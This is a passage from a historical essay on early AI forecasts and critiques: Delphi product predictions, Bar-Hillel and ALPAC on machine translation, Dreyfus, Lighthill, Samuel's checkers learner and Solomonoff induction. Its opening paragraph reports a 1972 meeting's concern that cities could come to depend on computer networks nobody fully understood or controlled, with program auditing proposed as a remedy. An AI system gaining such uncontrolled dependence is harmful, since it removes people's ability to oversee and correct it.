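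According to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), some of these researchers met in June 1972 to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. The group included Michie, McCarthy and researchers from IBM and Xerox, and met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como under the auspices of the Rockefeller Foundation. In Michie's account of the meeting, the danger was that computer networks would gradually come to run a city's electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and the inhabitants could end up depending on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. The group's suggested remedies included procedures for auditing programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. A respondent who pictured takeover this way, rather than as conquest by robots, could call the risk substantial without expecting a machine to have anything like an adult's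 abilities.

### Products for the 1980s

Firschein and colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, wrote that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought, and asked instead when particular products would exist. They tried out an initial list of twenty-one products on a workshop of engineers, who played consultants to an imaginary company choosing what to sell. The workshop judged thirteen of the products, including a machine that used an animal's brain and eyes, feasible and likely to be available within fifteen years.

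Forty-one AI experts then took part in a three-round Delphi study. The four researchers described the results in an article for IEEE Spectrum (1974). These were the expected prototype dates for the most demanding products:

| Product | What it would do | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Universal game player | Learn a new game by being taught it, as a person does, and play at any level from novice to master | by 1980 |
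| Automatic diagnostician | Take information directly from patients and diagnose them | about 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble goods using sight and touch | about 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Teach through conversation at close to a human teacher's level | early 1980s |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming information, connect facts and draw conclusions | early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech as accurately as a human typist | mid-1980s |

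These dates are very early. The experts expected the universal game player in about seven years, although people who understood chess, checkers or Go had needed to design each existing program carefully for its own game. The best voice typewriter engineers could have built then would have handled 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time. The robot tutor would need a great deal of language and common-sense knowledge to follow a student's unexpected questions and work out what the student had misunderstood.

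This optimism is hard to reconcile with the 1972 poll, in which the median respondent, asked only a year or so earlier, chose fifty years for the adult human level. The two groups may have had different members, and we don't know how much they overlapped. An expert could also consistently expect a good tutor in ten years and a machine that can do everything in fifty, since a tutor has only one job. But several of the products would need abilities that are useful far beyond their own job, and the experts may have underestimated this. They may also have given earlier dates because the questions described specific machines. Prototypes are also easier to promise than finished products, since nobody has to rely on them.

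The four researchers knew that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate what is possible later. If their experts shared this tendency, it could explain both the early dates for products and the late dates for human-level intelligence.

The researchers acknowledged that answering all three rounds took about five hours and that some experts who disliked the approach filled in the forms half-heartedly. The experts also rated their own expertise. Because real authorities tended to rate themselves too low and novices too high, most ratings ended up around "moderately expert" and gave little help in deciding whose answers to trust. The researchers tried to correct for this but did not think any correction was fully valid. The article gives a single approximate date for each product, without the spread of answers, so we can't tell whether the experts mostly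 agreed on 1980 for the game player or gave answers ranging from 1976 to never.

### Were the famous optimists unusual?

By 1972, Simon's deadline for machines that could do any work was eight years away, and most of his colleagues did not expect human-level machines by then. Minsky and Good, however, belonged to a substantial minority of the field. Good's latest central date was 1994, and Minsky's "generation" would have ended at about the same time. The 27 per cent who chose twenty years or less were at least as optimistic, and some of those who chose fifty years may have been nearly so.

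Their forecasts are famous partly because they published them. Grace points out that public statements about AI tend to be more optimistic than answers to surveys. This may be because a researcher who expects a thinking machine within twenty years has something exciting to write about, whereas one who expects it in sixty, or has no idea, will usually write about something else. Grace compared the poll with a collection of forecasts compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. Apart from the poll, the collection had only eleven predictions from before 1980. A twelfth entry, a survey credited to Firschein and Coles, was apparently the 1972 poll counted again because their paper mentions it. If the sixty-odd people in the poll and the eleven others disagree, it makes more sense to treat the eleven as the exceptions.

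Grace also found that the typical respondent in 1972 expected a longer wait than respondents in almost all later surveys up to 2015, whose medians were mostly thirty to forty years. We would expect the opposite if researchers had started out wildly optimistic and gradually become less so. The options in the 1972 poll may explain part of the difference, since a person who wanted to say thirty or forty years had to choose between twenty and fifty.

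None of this evidence shows what most researchers believed in 1957, when Simon and Newell made their predictions. The people polled in 1972 had seen fifteen more years of slow progress, and some of them may once have been as hopeful as Simon.

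## Why did success on small problems not convince the critics?

Most of the programs that impressed people in the 1950s and 1960s worked on problems that their programmers had chosen and simplified. Critics rarely disputed that the programs worked, but they denied that success on a small problem was evidence of progress towards the full one. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple working system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained about the fallacy for decades, credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

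Taken literally, the critics' argument would dismiss even good evidence. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds, and it was excellent evidence that longer flights would follow. A small success is misleading if the work required grows much faster than the size of the problem, or if the small version leaves out whatever makes the full problem hard. The critics' best evidence came from machine translation, where the small version left out nearly everything that made the full problem hard.

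### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, reported that early progress in machine translation had left many researchers feeling that a working system was "just around the corner". He called this an illusion. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make sense of the output, but the solved problems were the simplest and the "few" that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel knew the field well. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in June 1952, and in autumn 1958 he visited nearly all the major American research centres. By the end of that year, he estimated, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year.

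Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic translation could not match the work of an experienced human translator unless someone corrected the result. His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), and uses a short story. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story then says "The box was in the pen" and that John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" could mean only a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Any competent reader chooses the enclosure without noticing the choice, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose it.

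If a sentence says that a toy box is in a pen, the reader needs to know roughly how big these things are to tell that "pen" means a playpen, since the box would not fit inside a writing pen. Grammar doesn't help, because the sentence is grammatical with either meaning, and no translation dictionary of the time gave the sizes of things.

Many researchers hoped that the surrounding words would show which meaning of an ambiguous word was intended. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start machine translation research, suggested that a word becomes unambiguous if one can see enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The words are the same, but "pen" changes its meaning, so a program that chose the writing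 tool whenever an inkstand was nearby would get the second sentence wrong.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually first asked why one couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, he argued, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all in memory. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

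This is the weakest step in Bar-Hillel's argument. An infinite number of facts is no obstacle if a machine can derive them from a few stored ones, as he practically admits. The remaining difficulty is selecting the relevant facts from an enormous stock, which nobody in 1960 knew how to do. That difficulty supports his claim that such translation was out of reach "for the foreseeable future", but not his stronger claim, in the main survey, that it was unattainable "altogether". He also dismissed the encyclopedia without estimating how large it would have to be, and a later project called Cyc set out to write something like it by hand.

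Using even a tiny stock of common-sense knowledge was difficult. Michie described a problem by his Edinburgh colleague Robin Popplestone about a robot that cannot see or feel. Its world has two places, "here" and "there", and it can pick something up, let go, or move. Everything "here" is red, and the robot has to get a red thing "there". The plan is to let go of anything it is holding, go "here", pick something up and go "there". But to derive this plan by formal logic, the programmer must also state what each action leaves unchanged, for instance that letting go of one object does not move the others. Michie wrote that the need for such statements escalates in harder problems and makes automatic deduction unmanageable "even in the present toy problem". A programmer could avoid this by writing an ordinary simulation of the robot's world, but simple simulations stopped working well in more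 complicated worlds.

Bar-Hillel said he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, and he conceded that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a person would have to check the output. He was particularly worried about programs that always chose the most likely meaning, because their mistakes would read smoothly, with nothing to alert the reader. He recommended pairing a machine with a human editor, which he thought could soon be commercially practical.

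Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept thinking they were nearly finished. Looking up each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence might give tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of them, so the job looks almost done. Bar-Hillel called this an instance of the "80% fallacy" and argued that the last fifth of the work takes many times the effort of the first four fifths, though he gave no measurements to support that ratio.

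Other researchers shared much of this view. Anthony Oettinger, who worked on translation at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963). Shannon wrote in the same year that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, and called this next step "a rather formidable one".

### What ALPAC measured

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the government agencies funding this research. Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell engineer who had doubted the enthusiasts' hopes at MIT in 1961, and Oettinger was a member. Both were already sceptical, so the measurements in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) are better evidence than the committee's opinions.

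One set came from the American Institutes for Research, which tested readers on three English versions of Russian documents: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's translation system, and that output after an editor had corrected it. The table compares readers of the machine versions with readers of the human translation.

| Subject and version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
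|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited output | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% | 11% | 23% |

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, tested quality more directly. He had 36 people rate individual sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book about machines and thought. Half of the raters could read scientific Russian and half knew none. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, the raters without Russian gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones.

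Editing the output did not make the system economical. The Air Force's edited translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors and about $22 from a government service that employed part-time translators. The committee also found that the United States had more translators than it needed.

The most useful comparison for judging small demonstrations was between machine translations from 1954 and 1964. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a system with about 250 words and six rules of grammar. It produced readable sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal". Ten years later, four systems translated an article on space biology. The Air Force's system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a system based on Georgetown's translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". ALPAC remarked that the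 earlier samples were more readable than the later ones.

In 1954 the organisers had chosen simple sentences that the program could handle, whereas the 1964 systems, which were no worse, had to translate whatever the biologist had written. ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging", and Pierce added in a separate statement that work with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive. This is strong evidence for the critics, because people could learn almost nothing from the demonstration about how well a machine would translate an ordinary article.

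The failures of the 1960s systems are weaker evidence for Bar-Hillel's particular explanation, because those systems failed at tasks he had not claimed were impossible. A biological glossary would have prevented the errors involving cages and piglets. In one count of 7,573 corrections by editors, more than a third supplied missing words, often "a" or "the", and about an eighth changed the word order. Some of those corrections may have required knowledge of the subject, but many of the errors did not depend on the kind of knowledge in Bar-Hillel's example, the relative sizes of boxes and pens.

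ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, "and none is in immediate prospect", but it did not rule out the possibility. It quoted Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but thought no one could say when researchers would acquire the necessary basic knowledge. The committee recommended continued support for the study of language with computers as a science, without promises of practical translation.

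### Dreyfus and the abilities programs lacked

In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for RAND, Dreyfus extended the argument from translation to the whole of AI. He thought alchemists had also had some real successes and had mistaken them for progress towards turning lead into gold. According to Armstrong and colleagues, he found the same pattern almost everywhere in AI of early success, then grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He compared the field's claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is on his way to the Moon.

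A pattern of stalled projects doesn't show why they stalled, so Dreyfus also described what he thought the programs lacked. He named four human abilities:

- **Fringe consciousness.** A chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board, and this draws attention to the part that matters without a check of every piece.
- **Separating the essential from the inessential.** A person can see how a problem is structured before trying out solutions.
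- **Tolerating ambiguity.** A listener uses the situation to understand a remark and never has to consider most of its other possible meanings.
- **Perspicuous grouping.** People recognise a face or a familiar kind of object without going through a list of features.

Programs of the time had to replace all of this with explicit rules, lists, and trial and error. Dreyfus thought adding more rules would not help, because a person would need to judge when each rule applied, and a rule for that judgement would raise the same difficulty.

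Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the idea that knowledge can be stated as explicit rules back to Socrates, who wanted a definition of piety that he could use to judge any action. Plato thought that a cook who works by taste has no real knowledge, because the cook can't put the method into explicit instructions. Leibniz claimed that, with enough money and time, he could reduce all thought to the manipulation of numbers. Dreyfus thought AI researchers had inherited this project without noticing how much it assumed. He argued that people deal with a world that already has meaning for them, partly because they have bodies and needs, rather than collecting neutral facts and then working out which ones matter.

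His doubts were about digital computers that followed rules. He saw no reason in principle why one couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, using parts sufficiently like a human being's.

In his preface to Dreyfus's book, Oettinger identified its main weakness. Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, but it may only mean that the problem is very difficult and takes a long time to solve. Fifteen years of disappointment would look much the same in either case. Dreyfus's argument therefore depends on whether machines need the human abilities he described or can get the same results in some other way.

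Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's 1965 paper was largely correct in its criticisms of the programs of the day, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues are impressed that Dreyfus saw how much trouble ambiguity and context would cause, but they think he pushed his conclusions too far. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near" and that nobody could then do anything "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". Muehlhauser blames some of this on careless wording, since Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s. These judgements were all made in hindsight, and Muehlhauser admits he can't be sure he would have found the paper convincing at the time.

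### The chess match

According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus's paper, and often misrepresented it when they did. Oettinger complained that they had "simply shouted loud". Seymour Papert of MIT did write a long reply in 1968, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", accusing Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he criticised.

The best-remembered reply to the critics was a chess game. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and he emphasized that one had lost to a ten-year-old. Richard Greenblatt then wrote a much better program at MIT, Mac Hack, which beat Dreyfus in 1967. In its headline, a computing newsletter reported that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus.

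Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers would not improve. That is a fair reading of his sentence about amateur chess, and one game against a weak player couldn't refute his philosophical arguments. Mac Hack could only play chess, so its victory was no evidence that general intelligence was near.

The result was still awkward for Dreyfus. He had used chess as an example of fringe consciousness, and a program without it had found better moves than he had. Even if people need a certain ability to do a task well, a machine may not. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with correctly predicting in 1965 that decent chess computers were still a long way off. That seems generous given the match, because the prediction was correct only if "decent" means much better at chess than Dreyfus was.

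### Why search runs out of time

Chess also shows how the work can grow faster than the problem. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 ways to play the first two turns. The table gives the exact number of possible sequences as the game gets longer, and the time needed to examine them at a million a second, a speed far beyond any chess program of the period.

| Turns, counting both players | Possible sequences | Time at a million a second |
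|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 197,281 | a fifth of a second |
| 6 | 119,060,324 | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 84,998,978,956 | 24 hours |
| 10 | 69,352,859,712,417 | 2.2 years |

Each extra turn a program looks ahead multiplies the work by about 25 or 30, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two turns further. A program can do better by abandoning a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. Under ideal conditions, this doubles the depth it can reach in a given time, so the faster computer gains about four turns, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with depth.

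A chess program can't play perfectly by searching every possible game, since Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ of them. It can still play well, because looking a few turns ahead is enough to beat many people. For other problems, a partial search isn't enough. To prove by trial and error that dominoes can't cover a checkerboard with two opposite corners missing, a program has to eliminate every arrangement. The number of arrangements grows quickly with the size of the board. Dominoes can cover a complete board in 12,988,816 ways if it has eight squares a side and in about 259 billion ways if it has ten.

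Knowledge saves much more searching in some problems than in others. Michie gave the example of programs that interpret line drawings of solid objects. One kind of junction between three lines had about 125,000 combinations of labels for what the lines might represent, but only about 70 were physically possible. For one large amine, DENDRAL could only reduce the 14,715,813 possible structures to 1,284,792. A further measurement then left a single candidate. Success therefore depended on having the right piece of knowledge, and in every case people had supplied it.

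### Lighthill's report and the replies

James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, made this his main criticism of the field. The Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's AI research, had asked him for an independent assessment and published it in 1973. He divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or guide missiles. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the building of robots and general-purpose programs, was supposed to connect the other two.

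Lighthill thought that research on advanced automation and on computer models of the nervous system was worthwhile, although its results had been disappointing, and that neither area needed the robot-building work meant to link them. He said that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He argued that one general cause was their failure to appreciate the combinatorial explosion. A method that worked on a small stock of knowledge would fail on a large one, because the number of ways to combine the items grew explosively. The programs that did perform well drew heavily on human experience of one narrow subject, and he saw little in them that would carry over to a general-purpose machine.

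In a 1974 review, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main subject. He saw AI as the study of problem-solving and the structure of information, whether or not the results were useful to engineers or resembled anything in the brain. He also wrote that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning". They certainly had, and heuristic search was their response. But Lighthill's complaint was mainly about results, and after some twenty years researchers had still not solved the problem.

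Michie had the most to lose, since his robotics work at Edinburgh was in category B. He, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against Lighthill in a televised debate in 1973. Michie's *Nature* article of that February cites Lighthill's survey as forthcoming and argues the opposite case, though not as a reply. He compared AI to aerodynamics, which applies to birds as well as aeroplanes, and said that the goal was a theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. On this view, building a robot tests the theory, so separating engineering from the study of the brain would remove the work that connects them. He also thought that knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion. His examples from chemistry and vision showed that it sometimes did, but they did not answer Lighthill's point about generality, because knowledge of molecules does not help a program interpret drawings.

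Some people inside the field reached similar conclusions. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, he said, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the new methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, although Nelson (1967) noted soon after it appeared that only a few American institutions had such projects. According to one history quoted by Muehlhauser, Lighthill's survey led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. According to another, the promise of applications kept overall AI funding steady through the 1970s.

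## Why did the lack of a general learning program count against early dates?

DENDRAL and similar programs worked because people had typed in the necessary knowledge, which took experts years for one narrow job. The US Department of Labor's dictionary of occupations listed more than 12,000 in 1977. At an illustrative ten person-years each, programming them all would take 120,000 person-years.

That is too pessimistic, because occupations overlap and someone who knows one job can pick up a similar one quickly. But a machine could save labour in this way only if it had a general learning program, one that could acquire skill in many unrelated tasks from experience without being rewritten for each. Nobody had such a program. Anyone who expected human-level machines within twenty years was therefore also predicting, usually without saying so, that somebody would soon invent one. This counts mainly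 against being confident in an early date. It doesn't show that the date will be late, since an invention may come next year or never.

### Turing's child machine

Turing had noticed the labour problem by 1950. He estimated that the programming would take sixty people fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, and he wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program might be easy to write. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Turing did not calculate the saving, but one teacher working full-time for twenty years would be less than 1 per cent of the 3,000 person-years.

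Turing didn't expect the first child program to be good. The experimenter would try to teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped the process would be much faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it, whereas mutations are random.

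The teacher would reward or punish the machine to make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing saw that this would be very slow by itself, because the pupil learns so little from each reward or punishment. A boy who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before he finished. So the machine would also need to take instructions in some kind of language. Turing had experimented with a child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

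The plan depends heavily on a newborn's brain being nearly blank. If evolution has filled it with specialised mechanisms, someone has to program their equivalents before the teaching can start. The linguist Noam Chomsky believed that inborn structure specific to language helps children learn to speak. Papert (1980), in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, reports that Chomsky did not expect anyone to produce a "general learning theory" that was both informative and experimentally testable. Guy Cellérier, who took part in the same debate, thought this was too negative.

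### What Samuel's program learned

Samuel's checkers program was the best evidence that a machine could learn something difficult. Samuel gave it 38 features of a position that might matter, such as control of the centre and freedom to move. The program used 16 of them at a time in its scoring formula and had to find good weights for them.

Samuel's checkers program could learn without waiting to see who won each game. It scored the current position directly, then scored it again by looking several moves ahead. The second score was usually more reliable. If it was lower than the first, the program had overrated the position and should put less weight on the features that had made it look good. Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the field, that this let the program learn something from every move.

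The program checked its own evaluations against more of its own evaluations, so it could have learned to make them consistent while still playing badly. Samuel therefore fixed the value of being ahead in pieces, which gave the program what he called "a sense of direction". He also had it average over past experience so that a few odd positions would not distort the weights. After eight to ten hours of play, it played better than he did.

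Michie thought this helped to discredit the crude doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". The weights supported his view, because Samuel did not know what they should be. But Samuel had supplied the features. He called his list "redundant and incomplete", and the program could replace a poor feature with one in reserve but could not invent a new one.

Samuel's method could be reused, but the rest of the work had to be done again for each new task. For chess, someone would have had to write a new list of features, and the weights for checkers would have been useless. Most work outside games would have been harder still. The rules of checkers specify exactly what each move does, so a program can look ahead without error. A program for running a shop can't look ahead this way, and nobody knew what features it should use. Minsky listed the invention of useful new features among the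 important unsolved problems in pattern recognition.

### The credit-assignment problem

Suppose a machine makes forty moves in a game, thirty-nine of them good, and loses because of the other one. A trainer who sees only the result will punish all forty. Over many games, the good moves will appear in more wins than losses, so the training mistakes will average out, but this can take a long time. If a choice raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, it takes tens of thousands of games to show reliably that it helps.

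Minsky called the difficulty of working out which decisions deserve credit for a success the credit-assignment problem. He quoted Newell's doubt that a game's result, "win, lose or draw", contained enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. In a task involving a million decisions, Minsky wrote, giving each decision a millionth of the credit works if the decisions are nearly independent, but machines for which that is true are correspondingly weak at solving problems. He thought that many people working on "random neural nets" did not appreciate how urgent the difficulty was.

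His main example of failure was a program Richard Friedberg designed to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 random instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and checked whether they had done a small job, such as combining two binary digits in a particular way. After a success, it became more likely to use the same instructions in the same places. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. After Friedberg's group improved it repeatedly and gave it some useful instructions to start with, it was still slightly worse than chance.

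Friedberg's group regarded the improvement as encouraging. Minsky thought the changes had only made the search more random, which would bring the results closer to chance, and I think his argument was stronger. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so rewarding it separately makes little sense. Changing one instruction also tends to make either no difference or a very large one, so the program can't improve by small steps. The group did have some success when they broke a problem into parts and solved them in order, but that demonstration used no reward mechanism.

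Minsky agreed with Newell about rewarding a program for reaching intermediate goals. He also described a device that would learn which signals usually came before a reward and then treat those signals as rewards too, much as a chess player is pleased to capture a queen. The device might eventually work without a trainer, but he warned that its values could drift into something useless.

Minsky was convinced that a general learner would have to build on its earlier results. It would also need a graded series of problems, each solvable by fairly simple combinations of methods learned from the ones before. He saw only two alternatives, which were to give the machine advanced abilities at the start or to let it explore on the scale of biological evolution. Most of these remedies require the human work that learning was supposed to save, because somebody has to choose the intermediate goals, write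 the lessons or build the abilities. Minsky suggested that a machine might select its own lessons if its faculties matured slowly, but he had no such machine. In the same year, he said that machines might surpass us within our lifetime.

### Are there general methods to find?

In *Sophistication in Computers: A Disagreement* (1962), the engineers John Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory disagreed about whether pattern recognition has general methods, and even about whether "machine learning" refers to anything. Samuel's work shows why someone might doubt that it does. One of his programs adjusted weights and another stored old positions, and the two techniques had little in common except that both improved the play.

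Kelly and Selfridge reduced generalization to the very small problem of predicting the next integer in a sequence. Even this is harder than it looks, because different rules can produce the same first few numbers. Most people would continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each number is double the last. But the next number is 31 if the sequence gives the largest number of regions made by joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines, starting with one point and adding one each time.

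Both rules fit the first five numbers perfectly, so a program can't choose between them without a prior preference. If general methods exist, one set of preferences should work well for sequences from many sources. Otherwise, someone will have to supply new preferences for each kind of problem, as Samuel supplied the features for his checkers program.

Kelly and Selfridge found that their disagreement about general methods did not correspond to their forecasts for chess. This makes sense because a chess program can play well with lookahead and a handmade scoring formula, so someone can expect a machine champion soon and still think that general learning is hopeless.

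Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, found a mathematical answer to the question of which rule to prefer. He circulated the idea in 1960 and published a full account in 1964. Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a program made of coin tosses. The chance of getting any particular program of *L* binary digits is 2⁻ᴸ, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. Now take a sequence *x* that we have observed, and add up these chances for all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

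M(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾

Here *p* ranges over those programs and *L(p)* is the length of each. The method predicts by comparing M for each possible continuation of the sequence and favouring the one with the largest value. Every program that fits the data contributes to M, but the simple ones contribute most. Suppose the data are 0101010101. If a 20-digit program prints "01" for ever and a 28-digit program prints it five times and then switches to all ones, the first gets 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the second.

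This method is very general, because nobody has to specify in advance what kind of data to expect. Solomonoff later proved that its predictions converge on the correct probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data, even a partly random one. For binary data, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence of predictions is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the process. The choice of computer affects which programs are short, which can matter a lot when there are few data, but enough data will outweigh it.

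Nobody can run it, because calculating M exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print the required sequence, including those that have run for a long time and printed nothing. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish, and the same difficulty arises here. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M towards the right value, but there is no way to tell how close it is. Limiting the search doesn't help much, because there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 binary digits, and testing them at a million a second would take some 40 million billion years.

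Solomonoff had shown, despite some people's doubts, that learning in general is a coherent goal. Forecasters also needed to know whether any machine could do it with a practical amount of computation, which he had not shown. Minsky found Solomonoff's early work "overly cryptic" but thought it the most thorough treatment of how learning depends on the order of the lessons. Minsky remained sceptical of general schemes. Thirty years after his survey, he argued in *Logical vs. Analogical* that no single way of representing knowledge or solving problems is best, and that the search for "unified theories" had largely caused the limits of the machines of the day.

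### What was still missing in 1973

By the time Michie reported the 1972 poll, each of the seven abilities he required of a working model existed in some experimental program. But he judged inductive generalization, the ability he considered most interesting and central to intelligence, to be "still the least well understood".

He explained why a program needs this using the example of Samuel's program, which could recognise a stored position only if exactly the same one came up again. It would be far more useful to store a description of a whole class of positions that call for the same strategy, so that the program could act sensibly in a position it had never seen. A list of such descriptions, each with an action attached, is in effect a computer program, so a machine that could produce the list would be writing programs for itself, as Friedberg's machine had been meant to do.

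Michie thought there had been significant progress, and cited Patrick Winston's program at MIT as one example. Winston taught it what an arch is by showing it descriptions of arches made of blocks, along with "near misses" that were wrong in one important way. If the two uprights touched, for instance, the teacher said it was not an arch, and the program inferred that the uprights must be apart. This method avoids much of the credit-assignment problem, because only one important difference can explain why the example is wrong. But it requires a teacher who already understands arches and knows what the program has yet to learn, and Winston had also supplied the vocabulary of blocks, supports and contacts. His program was closer to Turing's classroom than Samuel's had been, but it was still far from a machine that could learn whatever someone chose to teach it.

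### Schwartz and McCarthy

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, raised the issue again in his 1986 report *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. He was concerned with self-organization, a machine's ability to take in loosely arranged information and, without human help, organize it well enough to use. Schwartz saw little sign that researchers knew how to achieve this, and thought the combinatorial explosion was an obstacle.

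McCarthy disagreed in his *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), writing that the main trouble with AI programs was that they were "too limited", not that they were too slow. Their vocabularies were too narrow to express the knowledge they needed. A few years earlier, he had given the example of MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. If told that a patient had cholera, he said, MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die long before then. MYCIN could not represent a patient getting worse over time, and running it on a faster computer would not have changed that.

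Schwartz also wanted researchers to extract precise mathematical problems from the field's confused goals and solve those. McCarthy thought too few of the mechanisms of intelligence would turn out to be such problems, and he used chess as his example. Hitech, a program that had recently won the Pennsylvania championship against human players, relied partly on brute force and partly on chess lore from both chess masters and programmers. One of the programmers' tricks was to keep a list of moves that had worked well in similar positions and try those first. This requires the program to recognise the "same move" in different positions, a small piece of generalization that people had to think of.

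In his notes, McCarthy doesn't really answer Schwartz on self-organization. Programs that lack the right concepts must either get them from people or find them themselves, and McCarthy's research was on how people could write them down. George Reeke and Gerald Edelman, two biologists, objected to this approach in *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). They accepted that a good representation makes many problems manageable, but said that finding the representation was the part that required intelligence, so a machine that got it from its designer had skipped that part.

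Theorists looked to the brain for a general way of learning, but Schwartz warned in *The New Connectionism* (1988) that it could not yet provide one. He wrote that they were attracted to the idea of a brain that starts out blank and learns by changing the connections between nerve cells, partly because so little was known about the brain's structure and the idea required few assumptions about it. There was good evidence for such changes in a few places, such as the part of the brain that learns to blink at a sound usually followed by a puff of air. Beyond that, hardly anyone knew where or how the brain stores memories, let alone how it learns anything abstract, so Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a blank notebook was still a guess.

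### Cyc and the opposite bet

If nobody could build a machine that learned from almost nothing, perhaps it was better to give a machine knowledge from the start. MIT's AI researchers had already planned to develop "packaged collections of knowledge" on many subjects, hoping to give programs some common sense. They described this plan in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency.

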